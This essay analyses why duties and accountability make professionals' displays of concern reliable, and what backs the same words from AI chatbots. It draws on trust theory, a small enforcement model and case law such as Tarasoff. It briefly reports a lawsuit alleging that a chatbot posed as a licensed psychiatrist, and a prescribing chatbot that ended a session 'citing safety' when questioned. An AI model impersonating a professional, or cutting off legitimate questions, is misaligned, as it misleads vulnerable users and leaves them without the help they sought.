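# Role duties and accountability as the backing for professionals' expressions of concern, and what AI systems have in their place

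## The argument and the terms it uses

A person who has talked about suicide may hear "I'm worried about you, and I want to make sure you're safe" from a friend, a licensed counselor or a chatbot. Nurses, counselors and doctors say such things every day. Their patients cannot directly observe whether the worry is real, and few ask. One explanation of why patients can still rely on these words is that licensing, professional duties and liability oblige the professional to act protectively, whatever he or she feels. AI systems now produce the same words for many people, and if that explanation is right, it matters what backs the words when software produces them.

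The three speakers differ in what they must do next. The friend ought to stay or call someone, and most people would think worse of a friend who expressed concern and then went home. But little can compel a friend to do more, and no board hears complaints about friends. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp et al., 2025) sorts relationships by the conduct people expect in them, and says that staying home to look after someone may seem "praiseworthy but not obligatory" between friends.

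The counselor has to find out how serious the danger is and act on it. In *AI therapy chatbots are crossing into impersonation*, the psychiatrist Muhamad Aly Rifai (2026) writes that a good therapist recognizes risk, evaluates safety, recommends a higher level of care and involves the family when needed. Rifai is describing good practice, and the legal duty comes from the *standard of care*, the level of skill and caution that the law expects of a competent member of a profession. A counselor who says the sentence and then lets the client leave without another question can face a complaint to the licensing board and a malpractice suit.

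The law places duties on people and organizations, not on software, so any duty to a chatbot's user falls on the *provider*, the company that builds or offers the system. Under California's law on companion chatbots, whose text GovBuddy reproduces, an operator may not let such a chatbot engage with users unless it maintains a protocol against suicide and self-harm content, which includes referring the user to a crisis service such as a hotline. *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025), by the law firm Skadden, explains that people injured by a breach can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. This duty is much more limited than the counselor's, because the provision requires a referral but doesn't require anyone to find out whether the user called.

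### Terms

*Displayed concern* means words, tone or gestures that express care for someone, whether or not the speaker feels any. *Felt concern* is the emotion or motive of caring, which the other person cannot observe directly. The two often occur together, but much paid work depends on people displaying concern even when they don't feel it.

The standard account of that work comes from *The Managed Heart*, the sociologist Arlie Russell Hochschild's 1983 study of flight attendants and bill collectors. At a Delta Airlines training session in the early 1980s, she heard a pilot tell recruits to "smile like you really mean it". She knew from months of interviews that flight attendants might feel anxious, bored or resentful behind the smile, as well as eager to serve. She called managing such feelings for a wage *emotional labor*, and she distinguished two ways of doing it. In *surface acting*,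 "we deceive others about what we really feel ..." (quoted in The Marginalian's *The Managed Heart*, 2024). In *deep acting*, the worker summons up the feeling and so doesn't have to fake it. A tired counselor is surface acting if she puts on a worried face for a client, and deep acting if she thinks about the client's children until she does worry.

Hochschild mainly wanted to know how this harms the worker. The argument here concerns whether the person who receives the display loses anything when it is only a display.

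A chatbot's sympathy is not surface acting in Hochschild's sense, which requires someone who feels one thing and shows another. Developers train a language model on a vast body of human writing to predict the next word, and the model composes a reply by picking one probable word after another. *Irresponsible Counselors* (Bertina and Shakeri, 2026) lists further training among the things that shape a model's behavior. This training favors replies that human or AI raters prefer. As a result of both stages, a message about despair tends to bring out the sort of words that people have written to others in despair.

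*Protective action* is a step that guards the person's interests, such as examining, referring, staying, warning or calling for help. A *role duty* is an obligation that comes with someone's position, whatever they feel. *Accountability* means having to answer for one's conduct to someone who can impose a penalty or order redress. Role duties and their enforcement are the *backing* of a display of concern when they make protective action likely to follow it. The *guarantor* is the person or body that is accountable if the action does not follow. For the counselor's sentence, that is the counselor and often her employer too. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* makes a similar point about AI, that suitable language and accountable care need separate assessment, and that patients must still be able to identify a responsible professional where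 advice requires clinical judgment.

### The premises

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. Patients cannot check whether a professional feels the concern that he or she displays, and they rarely try.
2. Patients are reasonable to rely on the display anyway.
3. Their reliance is reasonable because the professional's role obliges him or her to take protective action, and someone enforces the obligation.
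4. The professional does not have to feel concern for the obligation to do this work.
5. Nothing equivalent stands behind an AI system's display of concern.

The conclusion is that relying on an AI system's displayed concern is not reasonable in the way that relying on a professional's is, until something equivalent to the professional's role duties and accountability backs it.

Some elementary probability makes it clearer what premises 3 and 4 are for. Write D for a display of concern, F for felt concern and A for protective action. The patient sees D and wants to know how likely A is:

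P(A | D) = P(A | D, F) × P(F | D) + P(A | D, not F) × P(not F | D)

By premise 1, the patient has no good estimate of P(F | D), the chance that the feeling is there. That ignorance is serious if action depends mainly on feeling, but it hardly matters if professionals who feel nothing act almost as dependably as those who care, which backing is supposed to ensure. As an invented example, suppose that professionals feel concern in six displays out of ten and act in 95% of those cases. If they act in only 30% of the others, the patient gets protective action 69% of the time. If a well-enforced duty raises the 30% to 90%, the patient gets it 93% of the time. If the feeling is present in only two displays out of ten, the patient gets protective action 43% of the time without the duty and 91% with it.

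I think most readers will agree that premise 3 is the weak point of the argument, because it is an inference to one explanation when others are available.

Professions select and train their members, many of whom do care, and a patient may also know a particular doctor's record. If these factors provide most of the protection, patients would be nearly as safe without the licensing board, and the lack of such a board for AI would be a weaker objection to it.

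The words "in the same way" in the conclusion also leave room for other grounds for trusting chatbots, such as a long record of tests in which a system did the right thing. Unlike the more familiar complaint that AI systems have no feelings, the five premises don't depend on whether they do. In the interviews behind *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), most participants said the main difference between human and AI empathy was caring and resonating with another's emotion, which they thought required an inner life. If premise 4 is right, that difference is not the one that matters for safety. A chatbot that did worry, but for which nobody was accountable, would be in the friend's position, except that it could not come over in person.

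Psychiatrists interviewed in *Ethical evaluation of AI-supported mental health applications* voiced both complaints. One said that AI can imitate empathy but cannot build a therapeutic bond. Another thought AI could clearly assist but asked "who remains responsible when something goes wrong", and only this second complaint is premise 5.

### Who has argued for the premises

Premise 1 conflicts with the view of one chatbot user, a participant in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, who held that you can see whether empathy is real or feigned with a person but not with an AI. One person's confidence doesn't show that people can tell accurately, and there are reasons to doubt that they can. *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* (2026) cites a review of findings on people with psychopathic traits, who respond weakly to others' distress but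 can still represent what others think and feel. Correctly naming someone's pain is therefore poor evidence of caring about it, in humans as well as in software. Still, "cannot check" is probably too strong, because patients pick up something from a face or a voice. The argument needs only the claim that they cannot check reliably.

Economists call something a credence good if buyers cannot judge its quality even after buying it. Bertina and Shakeri draw on research that treats algorithmic advice as a credence good, where users who cannot judge the advice rely on fluent language and a confident tone. Displayed concern also fits the definition, whether it comes from a professional or an AI system. For example, a client who gets through a bad night will seldom know whether the counselor cared.

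The clearest statement of premises 2 and 3 comes from a lawyer. In *The urgent need for AI mental health regulation after Tumbler Ridge*, Nunnelley (2026) lists a human therapist's duties to keep what the patient says private, put the patient's interests first, work to the profession's recognized standard and get informed consent. Nunnelley argues that these duties make it safer for a patient to open up, and that "a web of legal safeguards helps make providers trustworthy". The word "helps" leaves room for character and training to contribute too, and premise 3 is more plausible with the same qualification.

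Two psychiatrists have made a similar argument from clinical practice. One of them, Rifai, was responding to a lawsuit in which Pennsylvania alleges that a Character.AI chatbot posed as a licensed psychiatrist and gave an invalid license number. Rifai says a license represents training, state oversight, malpractice exposure and a duty to protect vulnerable patients, whereas AI "sounds caring" but has no license, duty or accountability. Rifai also says AI lacks "real judgment", but that is a different objection, because a chatbot could have excellent judgment and still have no license that could be revoked.

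Lazarus (2026), in *AI clinical judgment is what AI chatbots still lack*, tried a platform that Utah had allowed to renew prescriptions without a physician. He is 72 and has chronic kidney disease, and he asked about his low iron stores. The chatbot was polite and reassuring, and offered him a human doctor for $39, for "peace of mind". When he challenged it about its gaps, it ended the session, citing safety. In 36 pages of terms of service, the company disclaimed liability for inaccuracies and told users to verify everything with a qualified clinician. In the vocabulary above, the company had tried to make the user the guarantor. Lazarus writes that physicians cannot do that, because their authority is "conditional and revocable". This was a single trial, and it was more about clinical confidence than expressions of concern, but the gap between the display and the terms of service is the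 one that premise 5 describes.

None of these three essays contains premise 4, but writing about what caring work is like supports it. Earp and colleagues separate "caring about" someone, a stable motive to meet that person's needs for their own sake, from "caring behavior", which meets the needs whatever the motive. Nurses feed and wash patients as part of their job, whether or not they have grown fond of them. Earp and colleagues explain this by the wage rather than the duty, but pay explains why a nurse comes to work better than it explains why a nurse who has stopped caring halfway through a shift must still answer the call bell. An essay on the site KevinMD, *Is it time to embrace augmented empathy while using artificial intelligence* (2025), makes the same observation about doctors, who offer comforting words "sometimes more out of duty than emotional resonance".

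*Clinician views on optimism and empathy in primary care consultations* reports that the Society for General Internal Medicine defines clinical empathy as correctly acknowledging another's emotional state "without experiencing that state oneself". This definition gives premise 4 only limited support, because a doctor who does not share a patient's dread can still want very much for the patient to live, and that wish is felt concern. Premise 4 covers the harder case of the doctor who has no such wish and acts anyway. Some writers would also reject the premise as beside the point. Kreitmair, in *The Fundamental Fallacy of “Empathic AI”*, argues that patients may expect mutual recognition in a clinical encounter, which a chatbot cannot give and which she considers more fundamental than empathy.

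Of the argument's premises, premise 5 has the most support from other writers. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) describes chatbot care as "responsiveness without obligation and empathy without consequence". *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) reports that such systems already serve as an informal mental health service without the accountability mechanisms of professional care. Researchers at Brown University drew a similar contrast after a study of AI counselors. Bertina and Shakeri call the result "advisory intimacy without a subject", meaning that the user experiences understanding and support while responsibility is scattered among model designers, service providers, regulators and the user. But scattered responsibility is still responsibility, and the California law already lets some users sue a company. Whether premise 5 is true therefore depends on what counts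 as "equivalent", and new statutes or court rulings could make it false in some jurisdictions but not others.

### What people rely on and what they may rely on

The argument mixes two claims that need different evidence. The descriptive claim is that patients rely on professionals' displayed concern, perhaps because they know of the duties behind it. The normative claim is that patients may rely on it, meaning that their reliance is reasonable in the actual circumstances. Earp and colleagues draw the same distinction in their own work. They describe what people expect of friends, nurses or bosses, and add that the description does not show those expectations to be desirable.

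Premise 1 is descriptive, and premise 2 and the conclusion are normative. Premise 3 is partly descriptive and partly normative. Statutes and disciplinary records can show that the duties exist and that someone enforces them, but not that the duties and their enforcement are what make reliance reasonable. Philosophers who write about trust disagree about the normative part.

Either claim can be true without the other. Inspections make it reasonable to step into an elevator, even though most people who do so have never thought about the inspector. The same may be true of a patient who has never heard of a licensing board. If so, a survey showing that patients seldom think about licenses would count against the descriptive claim but not the normative one. With AI, the reverse can happen, and people may trust an expression of concern without good reason. Nunnelley cites a Harvard Business Review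 analysis that ranked "therapy and companionship" as the leading use of generative AI in 2025, so many people evidently do turn to these systems for support. The ranking doesn't show how many of them take a chatbot's "I'm worried about you" as a sign that somebody will act.

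## How a duty can stand in for a feeling

Whether a duty can make it reasonable to rely on displayed concern depends partly on what trust is. Most philosophers hold that trusting someone involves relying on them, but they disagree about what else it involves. The philosopher Katherine Hawley (2016), in *Trust, Distrust, and Epistemic Injustice*, illustrates the difference between reliance and trust with a coffee date. If her friend doesn't show up, she may feel that the friend owes her an apology. She would be confused to resent the coffee for failing to keep her awake, though she might reasonably resent a barista who served her decaf by mistake. If trust also requires a feeling in the other person, no duty can supply it, and the patient of a dutiful but indifferent doctor relies on the doctor without trusting him.

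### Four accounts of trust

Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), argued that trust differs from mere reliance because it depends on the other person's goodwill. She imagined shoppers who have learned that someone is poisoning food on the shelves. They may have to keep buying food and may count on other people's fear of the new security guards, but they no longer trust those people. On this view, a patient whose doctor examines her only because he fears a lawsuit is in the same position as the shoppers. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* likewise notes that, on a goodwill view, counting on someone to act selfishly is not trusting them, however confident the prediction.

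Baier left more room for duties than this suggests. She wrote that people take it for granted that workers will do what their jobs require, and that the existence of a standard occupation creates "a climate of some trust" in those who hold it. She granted, adapting a line of David Hume's about promises, that people can come to rely on help from someone who feels no real kindness toward them. But she considered trust in contracts a limiting case, in which people take fewer risks for lesser goods.

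Baier's reason was that people who entrust something valuable to someone usually leave that person discretion over how to look after it. She let a plumber into her basement without making him promise not to plant explosives, because nobody thinks to list such things, and she could not have listed the right ways to clear a drain without being a plumber herself. Surgeons have the same discretion, and a careless one can pass off the result as an honest judgment that turned out badly. Similarly, a counselor whose duty is to ask about suicide can ask in a tone that invites the answer "no". That counselor has followed the rule but learned nothing, and one with some goodwill would have asked differently.

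Goodwill has its own problems as a foundation for trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* reports the objection that people trust strangers without presuming they have goodwill. Goodwill is also not enough. In Baier's own example, a babysitter decides, with the best intentions, to paint the nursery purple. A role sets limits as well as duties, and a devoted nurse who ignored those limits could do a great deal of harm.

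The political scientist Russell Hardin based trust on the trusted person's own interests. In a passage from *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002) that InterPARES Trust reproduces, he writes that "you value the continuation of our relationship" and so have a reason to take my interests into account. This describes a therapist in private practice who wants her clients to come back. It fits an emergency room less well, because the doctor and the patient may never meet again. A license can give the doctor a similar reason, since the doctor wants to keep it whoever the patient is.

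The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects to Hardin's account with the case of an employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he wants to keep them around to daydream about. He is reliable, but the women would not call him trustworthy if they knew his motive. Paid care raises a milder version of the problem, because a therapist who charges by the session has an interest in the client's return, which is not quite the same as an interest in the client's recovery.

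In "Trust, Distrust and Commitment" (2014), Hawley argued that to trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and will do it. Roles can confer such commitments, even unwelcome ones. To be trustworthy in some respect, it is enough "to behave in accordance with one's commitment, regardless of motive" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). This is close to premise 4, that the obligation can be effective even if the professional doesn't feel concern. Margaret Urban Walker holds a related view, that people trust others to act as they should, and that pride in one's role or fear of penalties is a sufficient motive.

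Karen Jones's view falls between Hawley's and Baier's. On her account, a trustworthy person treats the fact that someone is counting on them as a reason to act. They may act from duty and need not feel affection, but they cannot be completely indifferent, because an indifferent person is unlikely to see another's dependence as a reason to act.

*Commitment in cases of trust and distrust* argues against Hawley's account and proposes a repair. *Towards a Non-Reliance Commitment Account of Trust* (2024) keeps the commitment but treats trust as a belief about what would happen if one relied on someone, not as a form of reliance. That seems right for a patient who has a doctor's night number and never calls it.

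The most important criticism here comes from Andrew Kirton, who describes an enlisted sailor whose ship had sunk. The officers were fairly safe on lifeboats while the enlisted men struggled in the water, but the rescuers followed their duty to take the officers first. The sailor had trusted them to ignore that duty and felt betrayed. So it matters to whom someone owes a duty. A clinician whose firmest obligations are to a hospital or an insurer could meet those obligations and still fail the patient.

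In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, excerpts from her BBC Reith Lectures, Onora O'Neill (2002) argues that people place trust well when they can trace an undertaking to a particular source and make some checks on it. For a patient, a professional duty is then one piece of evidence among others, and it is good evidence only if somebody can check whether professionals keep to it. O'Neill adds that "all guarantees are incomplete", and that trust would be unnecessary if they were complete.

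O'Neill also warned that accountability can damage what it is supposed to protect. British professionals of the time had to meet targets that officials had chosen because they were easy to measure. Doctors complained that record-keeping left them less time to listen to patients and find out what was wrong. She called instead for "intelligent accountability", in which people with enough time and experience judge the work itself.

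For Hawley and Walker, a duty can replace a feeling without further conditions. For Hardin, it can do so if the professional would lose something he or she values by breaking the duty, and for O'Neill, if someone can check whether the professional keeps it. Only Baier would call the result mere reliance, at least where fear is the professional's sole motive. Premise 3 holds even if she is right, because the argument concerns reasonable reliance and Baier accepts that people can rely on others' fear. Her account is also a warning about the decisions that a duty leaves open.

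The dispute matters even less when the guarantor is an organization. In *Trustworthy Groups and Organisations*, Hawley argues that people can explain and justify most of their dealings with groups, such as companies and hospitals, without distinguishing trustworthiness from reliability. For example, a patient who asks whether a hospital will act when it should doesn't also need to ask whether it means well.

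### Obligations where buyers cannot judge

Economists came to study professional duties by asking how anyone sells a service that the buyer cannot assess, a question Kenneth Arrow took up in "Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care" (1963). A patient cannot test a treatment before having it, and serious illness is too rare for her to learn much from experience. The doctor knows far more than she does, and both of them know it. If she could pay by results or insure herself against a treatment's failure, she would have a guarantee whatever the doctor knew. Without that guarantee, she wants assurance that the doctor is using that knowledge for her benefit. Arrow concluded that the obligation to give the best care is part of what the doctor sells, even though the buyer cannot inspect it thoroughly.

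The obligation Arrow described was more social than legal. Patients expect a doctor to show a concern for their welfare that they would not expect from a salesman, and doctors signal it by avoiding the appearance of maximizing profit. Arrow thought licensing helped, but he noted a colleague's objection that entry requirements guarantee training but not continued good performance. He explains why patients need the duty but says much less about who would catch a doctor who ignored it.

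In a retrospective quoted by the Cato Institute, Robinson finds it ironic that Arrow's article set out this view of doctors just before a "massive and largely successful assault" on it. The critics Robinson has in mind rejected the principle that patients must trust in doctors' benevolence. Their objection is less of a problem for premise 3 than for Arrow, since anyone who doubts doctors' benevolence has more reason to want an enforced duty.

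Thomas Schelling had already explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) how enforcement makes promises believable. He noted that textbooks list the right to be sued among a corporation's privileges, and he argued that this right is the power to make a promise. A lender has little reason to believe a company that can't be sued. Exposure to a lawsuit is a burden once the company has broken its word, but the company could not have borrowed without it. Malpractice law gives a counselor the same power, because it lets her offer strangers a reason to believe her that doesn't depend on their knowing her.

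But Schelling's borrower and lender can both afford lawyers. Baier pointed out that promises and contracts mainly serve adults with roughly equal power to enforce them, and that young children and ill people do not fully have that power. A client in a suicidal crisis is in no condition to enforce a counselor's duty. For the duty to protect that client, someone else must be able to enforce it, such as a licensing board, an employer or the client's family.

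### A simple model

A small model shows how enforcement and motive combine. A professional takes protective action when

m + pL > c

Here m is the professional's own motive, p is the chance that someone catches and penalizes a failure to act, L is the loss the professional would then suffer, and c is the cost of acting. The amounts m, L and c are in dollars, so m is the most the professional would give up to act if nobody could ever find out. The figures below are illustrative, not estimates.

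Suppose that staying late with a distressed client costs a counselor $200 in time and trouble, and that being penalized for leaving would cost her $50,000. She has no motive of her own to stay, so m = 0. If p, the chance of a penalty, is 1%, the expected penalty is $500, so she stays. If p is 0.1%, the expected penalty is $50, so she goes home. She would then stay only if her own motive were worth more than $150 to her.

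If p is above c/L, which here is 0.4%, enforcement is enough by itself, and the client loses nothing by not knowing how the counselor feels. If p is lower, the counselor's motive has to make up the difference, c − pL.

A small change in circumstances can move p across that line. A penalty follows only if someone notices the failure, someone complains, and a board or court finds against the counselor. If the chances of these steps are 50%, 10% and 20%, p is 1%. If hardly anyone can tell that she should have stayed, so only 5% of such failures are noticed, p is 0.1%.

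The model can also reproduce the invented figures in the earlier probability example, where a well-enforced duty raised the rate at which unfeeling professionals act from 30% to 90%. Suppose the cost of acting varies evenly between $0 and $1,000 from case to case. An unfeeling professional then acts in 30% of cases if the expected penalty is $300, and in 90% if it is $900. With L at $50,000, p has to rise from 0.6% to 1.8%. Acting costs the most in the remaining 10% of cases, which may include those of the patients who most need someone to stay.

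Motive in this model covers more than felt concern. A nurse who answers the call bell because that is what nurses do has a positive m, even if she feels nothing for the patient. A duty can therefore replace a feeling, partly because people fear penalties and partly because people trained for a role come to regard its duties as reasons in themselves.

The model's simple sum leaves out O'Neill's worry because it treats m as unaffected by a rise in p. A counselor with m = $160 and p = 0.1% has a total of $210, so she stays. A new inspection regime triples p, which raises the expected penalty from $50 to $150, but it also reduces her pride in the work, and m falls to $40. Her total is now $190, so she leaves. Inspectors also penalize what they can see, such as a missing risk-assessment form, and the expected penalty then gets the form filled in whether or not anyone has listened to the client.

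Someone also has to catch professionals who fail in their duties. The sociologist Susan Shapiro's "The Social Control of Impersonal Trust" (1987) examines this problem for people who depend on agents they don't know. Personal ties can't keep such agents honest, so societies appoint what she called guardians of trust, who restrict entry to an occupation, write procedures, police conduct and provide something like insurance against betrayal. But the guardians are agents too, and the public is often no better able to check on them than on the professionals. Adding another layer of guardians raises the same problem. O'Neill thinks the old question of who will guard the guardians has no complete answer.

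Enforcement doesn't have to be complete, since p only has to exceed c/L. Several imperfect guardians can together raise p that far if they don't all depend on one another. Suppose that a licensing board penalizes 0.3% of failures, and that the courts, acting independently, do the same. Neither alone would make the indifferent counselor stay, because the expected penalty from each is $150. Together they penalize about 0.6% of failures, which raises the expected penalty to roughly $300, enough to make the counselor stay. If the courts heard only about failures that the board had already penalized, they would add nothing to p.

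### Five conditions for adequate backing

Backing is adequate when it makes a professional likely to act protectively even if they feel nothing. The list below of what that requires is this report's own summary, based on the model and the writers above.

1. Someone has a stated duty to this person.
2. The bearer of the duty is able to act.
3. Someone can detect a failure.
4. The penalty or compensation matters to the bearer.
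5. The bearer has no easy way to disclaim the duty.

Without a stated duty, nobody can say whether the counselor who went home failed at anything. The statement cannot list every step, for the reason Baier gave about plumbers, so it usually has to refer to what a competent member of the profession would do. The words "to this person" are there because of cases like Kirton's shipwreck.

The bearer's ability to act is an assumption of the model, so it is easy to overlook. Even a large fine cannot make a volunteer on a telephone line send help if the volunteer has no way to send it. The duty then has to fall on whoever runs the line and decides what volunteers can do.

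Detection determines p. Patients often cannot judge the care they receive, so detection cannot depend on their complaints alone. Records, colleagues and inspectors can reveal failures that patients miss.

The penalty L includes only what the bearer personally stands to lose. If an insurer pays all of a $50,000 judgment, the professional's L may be close to zero, unless the judgment also puts a license or a job at risk. A company with few assets is similarly protected, since it can't lose more than it owns. The model also leaves out that compensation helps the injured person even when the threat of paying it failed to prevent the harm.

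A company that could cancel its exposure to lawsuits in the small print would undo all of this, because it would also give up what Schelling called the power to make a promise. Arrow mentioned that courts generally refuse to enforce clauses that excuse a party from liability. The prescription platform that Lazarus tried was attempting something similar with its 36 pages of terms.

Hawley notes that people take responsibility for the truth of what they assert, but nobody holds them responsible for what they say in their sleep, so sleep talk makes them neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy. Her point can be extended to disclaimers, though she was not writing about them. A provider that lets its system express concern but disclaims responsibility for whatever the system produces is asking users to treat the concern as sleep talk, even though the wording of "I'm worried about you" gives them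 no reason to do so.

A larger penalty can partly make up for a lower chance of detection, and vice versa. If the chance of detection falls to a tenth of what it was, a penalty ten times as large offsets the drop, as long as the bearer of the duty has that much to lose. But no penalty makes up for a duty owed to someone other than the patient, or for a bearer who cannot act. Where the backing falls short, patients depend on the professional's own motives, and by premise 1 they cannot reliably check whether those motives include concern.

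## What nurses, counselors and doctors owe the people they treat

A counselor who tells a client "I'm worried about you" has several legal duties to that client, whether or not she is worried. Most of these duties come from court decisions and some from statutes, and professional codes add others. They vary between countries and, in the United States, between states.

### Care, consent and confidentiality

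The broadest duty is to meet the standard of care. A patient who sues for negligence has to prove that the professional owed them a duty of care and fell short of the standard, and that this caused an injury a court can compensate. Accepting someone as a patient normally creates the duty. The Supreme Court of California set out a typical version of the standard in *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), which requires a therapist to exercise the "reasonable degree of skill, knowledge, and care" that members of the specialty ordinarily use in similar circumstances. Competent professionals can disagree, so a therapist who judged carefully but wrongly isn't negligent.

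A negligence claim can fail even when a doctor has clearly breached a duty, if the breach didn't cause the harm. In Barnett v. Chelsea and Kensington Hospital, an English case from the late 1960s, three night watchmen came to a casualty department vomiting after drinking tea. The doctor on duty didn't examine them, and told a nurse by telephone to send them home. One of them died of arsenic poisoning a few hours later. The judge found that the doctor should have examined the man, but his widow's claim failed because he would have died anyway.

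Professionals must also tell patients about the risks of a treatment before patients agree to it. The House of Lords considered how much they must tell in *Sidaway v. Bethlem Royal Hospital Governors and Ors* (1985), where a surgeon had not mentioned a small risk of damage to the patient's spinal cord. The UK Human Rights Blog's *Supreme Court reverses informed consent ruling* (2015) explains that, under this decision, patients could not sue over a risk if other reasonable doctors would also not have mentioned it.

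The UK Supreme Court (2015) abandoned that rule in *Montgomery v. Lanarkshire Health Board*. Nadine Montgomery had diabetes, and her obstetrician did not tell her that her baby's shoulders might get stuck during the birth. They did, and her son suffered severe injuries. The trial judge followed *Sidaway* and also found that a warning would have made no difference because she would not have chosen a caesarean. The Supreme Court disagreed on both points. Doctors in the United Kingdom must now disclose any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider significant. American states are split between the two tests.

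Under the duty of confidentiality, professionals need a good reason to pass on what patients tell them. The US Supreme Court's decision in Jaffee v. Redmond (1996) protects what patients tell their therapists. *Defining the Legal Boundaries of Psychiatric Confidentiality* explains that it does so because psychotherapy requires an assurance of privacy.

The English Court of Appeal's decision in *W v. Egdell* (1989) shows where that assurance ends. A man held in a secure hospital after killing five people had applied to a tribunal, and his lawyers hired the psychiatrist Henry Egdell to report on him. Egdell concluded that the man was still dangerous, so the lawyers withdrew the application. Egdell sent his report to the hospital anyway. The court held that public safety justified the disclosure, but its decision did not oblige him to make it.

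### Staying with patients and reporting abuse

A professional who has accepted a patient cannot simply stop treating them. The American Medical Association's code directs doctors who want to end a relationship to give the patient enough notice to find another doctor. The American Counseling Association's 2014 code forbids counselors to abandon clients and requires them to help arrange further treatment when needed.

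One judge, Justice Sopinka, applied a similar rule in the Supreme Court of Canada's *Norberg v. Wynrib* (1992). Laura Norberg was addicted to painkillers, and Morris Wynrib, an elderly doctor, gave them to her in exchange for sex. When she asked for help with the addiction, he advised her to "just quit". Sopinka held Wynrib liable for failing to treat her. Wynrib had never clearly told Norberg that he was no longer her doctor, and she had never agreed to end the treatment, so his duty lasted until she went to a rehabilitation center on her own initiative.

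Wynrib also claimed he had felt compassion for her. Three other judges replied that this "did not square with his flagrant disregard for her need for treatment". They judged his professed concern by what he had done, which is consistent with the argument here.

Every American state requires some professionals to report suspected child abuse. In California, doctors, nurses and counselors must report by telephone as soon as they practicably can and follow up in writing within 36 hours. In Landeros v. Flood (1976), a doctor treated an 11-month-old girl for a broken leg, failed to recognize that someone had beaten her, and sent her home, where she suffered further injuries. California's highest court allowed her to sue him. Other countries leave more to the professional's judgment, and *Caught between confidentiality and compulsion* describes a mix of mandatory and discretionary rules across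 India, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia.

### Tarasoff and the duty to protect

The best-known American decision on therapists' duties concerned a woman who was not a patient. In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar was a graduate student and a voluntary outpatient at a University of California hospital in Berkeley. He told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from a summer in Brazil. He did not name her, but Moore could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff.

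Moore and two colleagues decided to have Poddar committed for observation, and Moore asked the campus police for help, first orally and then by letter. Officers took Poddar into custody, found him rational and released him when he promised to stay away from Tarasoff. Moore's superior, Harvey Powelson, then asked the police to return the letter, told staff to destroy the copies and Moore's notes, and ordered that nobody try to detain Poddar. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents. Poddar persuaded Tarasoff's brother to share an apartment with him near her home. On October 27, after she returned, Poddar went to her house and killed her.

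Her parents alleged these facts in a lawsuit, which a trial court dismissed. On appeal, the therapists argued that they owed Tarasoff no duty. American law does not usually require people to control someone else's conduct or warn those it endangers. There is an exception for people who have a special relationship with either the dangerous person or the person at risk. Courts had already held doctors liable when they negligently failed to diagnose a patient's disease and someone else caught it.

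In 1974 the Supreme Court of California ruled that therapists have a *duty to warn*. In 1976, after rehearing the case, it replaced that duty with a broader *duty to protect*. When a therapist determines, or by professional standards should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone, the therapist must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. This may mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking other steps.

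The American Psychiatric Association objected that therapists' predictions of violence are wrong more often than right. The court answered that saving lives justified some unnecessary warnings. The defendants also argued that patients would stop confiding in therapists, and the court replied that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins". Justice Mosk agreed with the result only because these therapists had predicted the killing. He rejected liability for failing to predict violence that other therapists would have foreseen.

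The court allowed the parents to amend their complaint and sue the therapists for failing to warn, but it did not find that the therapists had been negligent. State law gave the therapists immunity for failing to confine Poddar, and the police owed Tarasoff no duty to warn, although they had been the last to detain him.

California's legislature narrowed the rule in 1985, making therapists liable only if the patient has communicated a serious threat of violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. This is close to Mosk's position. Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, reports that a 2013 amendment changed the duty from "warn and protect" to "protect". Therapists can meet this duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police.

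Among other states, some require therapists to act, while others only protect them from liability if they choose to disclose a threat. Connecticut takes the permissive approach. *Duty of Mental Health Professionals to Warn of Potentially Violent Conduct* (2013), from the state legislature's Office of Legislative Research, explains that therapists there may disclose an imminent risk of injury to the patient or others but don't have to.

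The most recent count is Lior's. Two earlier ones appear in *Tarasoff at Twenty-Five* (Herbert and Young, 2002) and *The Tarasoff Rule* (Johnson, Persad and Sisti, 2014), which relied mainly on a 2012 review.

| Survey | Mandatory duty | Permission only | No rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert and Young, 2002 | 27 | 9 | 13 |
| Johnson and colleagues, 2014 | 33 | 11 | 6 |
| Lior, 2026 | 29 | 17 | 4 |

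The figures don't show a trend, because the surveys classify states differently. Johnson and colleagues explain that courts in Alabama and Georgia had said they were prepared to impose the duty if a suitable case came before them. The 2012 review counted both states as having a mandatory duty, while the 2002 review counted them as having no rule. Johnson and colleagues say North Carolina has a mandatory duty, but Coverys, a malpractice insurer, says it has none.

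Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a duty. NCSL, the National Conference of State Legislatures, says that New York made its duty mandatory in 2013, but PLUS (2026), an association for liability underwriters, calls the state permissive. Both descriptions are defensible, because New York therapists can choose whether to warn the victim but must report dangerous patients to county officials, who can pass the report on so that the state can restrict the patient's access to guns. Similarly, Texas courts have rejected the duty, but a Texas statute permits disclosure.

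A therapist can be held liable for giving a warning as well as for keeping silent. *Status of the Psychiatric Duty to Protect, Circa 2006* mentions a psychiatrist who was held liable for breach of confidentiality after issuing a warning. Johnson and colleagues recommend that therapists discuss a possible warning with the patient first. They cite evidence from therapists that warnings discussed beforehand did not harm the relationship with the patient and sometimes helped it, while warnings given without discussion damaged it.

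### Whether doctors are fiduciaries

Nunnelley's list of a therapist's duties included putting the patient's interests first, and lawyers often express this by calling the professional a fiduciary. A *fiduciary duty* is a legal duty to act loyally in the interests of someone who has entrusted you with power over their affairs. Trustees, lawyers and company directors owe this duty. A judge's speech on the Federal Court of Australia's *Breach of fiduciary duty* page says there is no single universal definition, but two of the judges in *Norberg* listed three marks of a fiduciary relationship. The fiduciary has some discretion or power, the fiduciary can use it unilaterally to affect the other person's legal or practical interests, and the other person is peculiarly vulnerable to its use.

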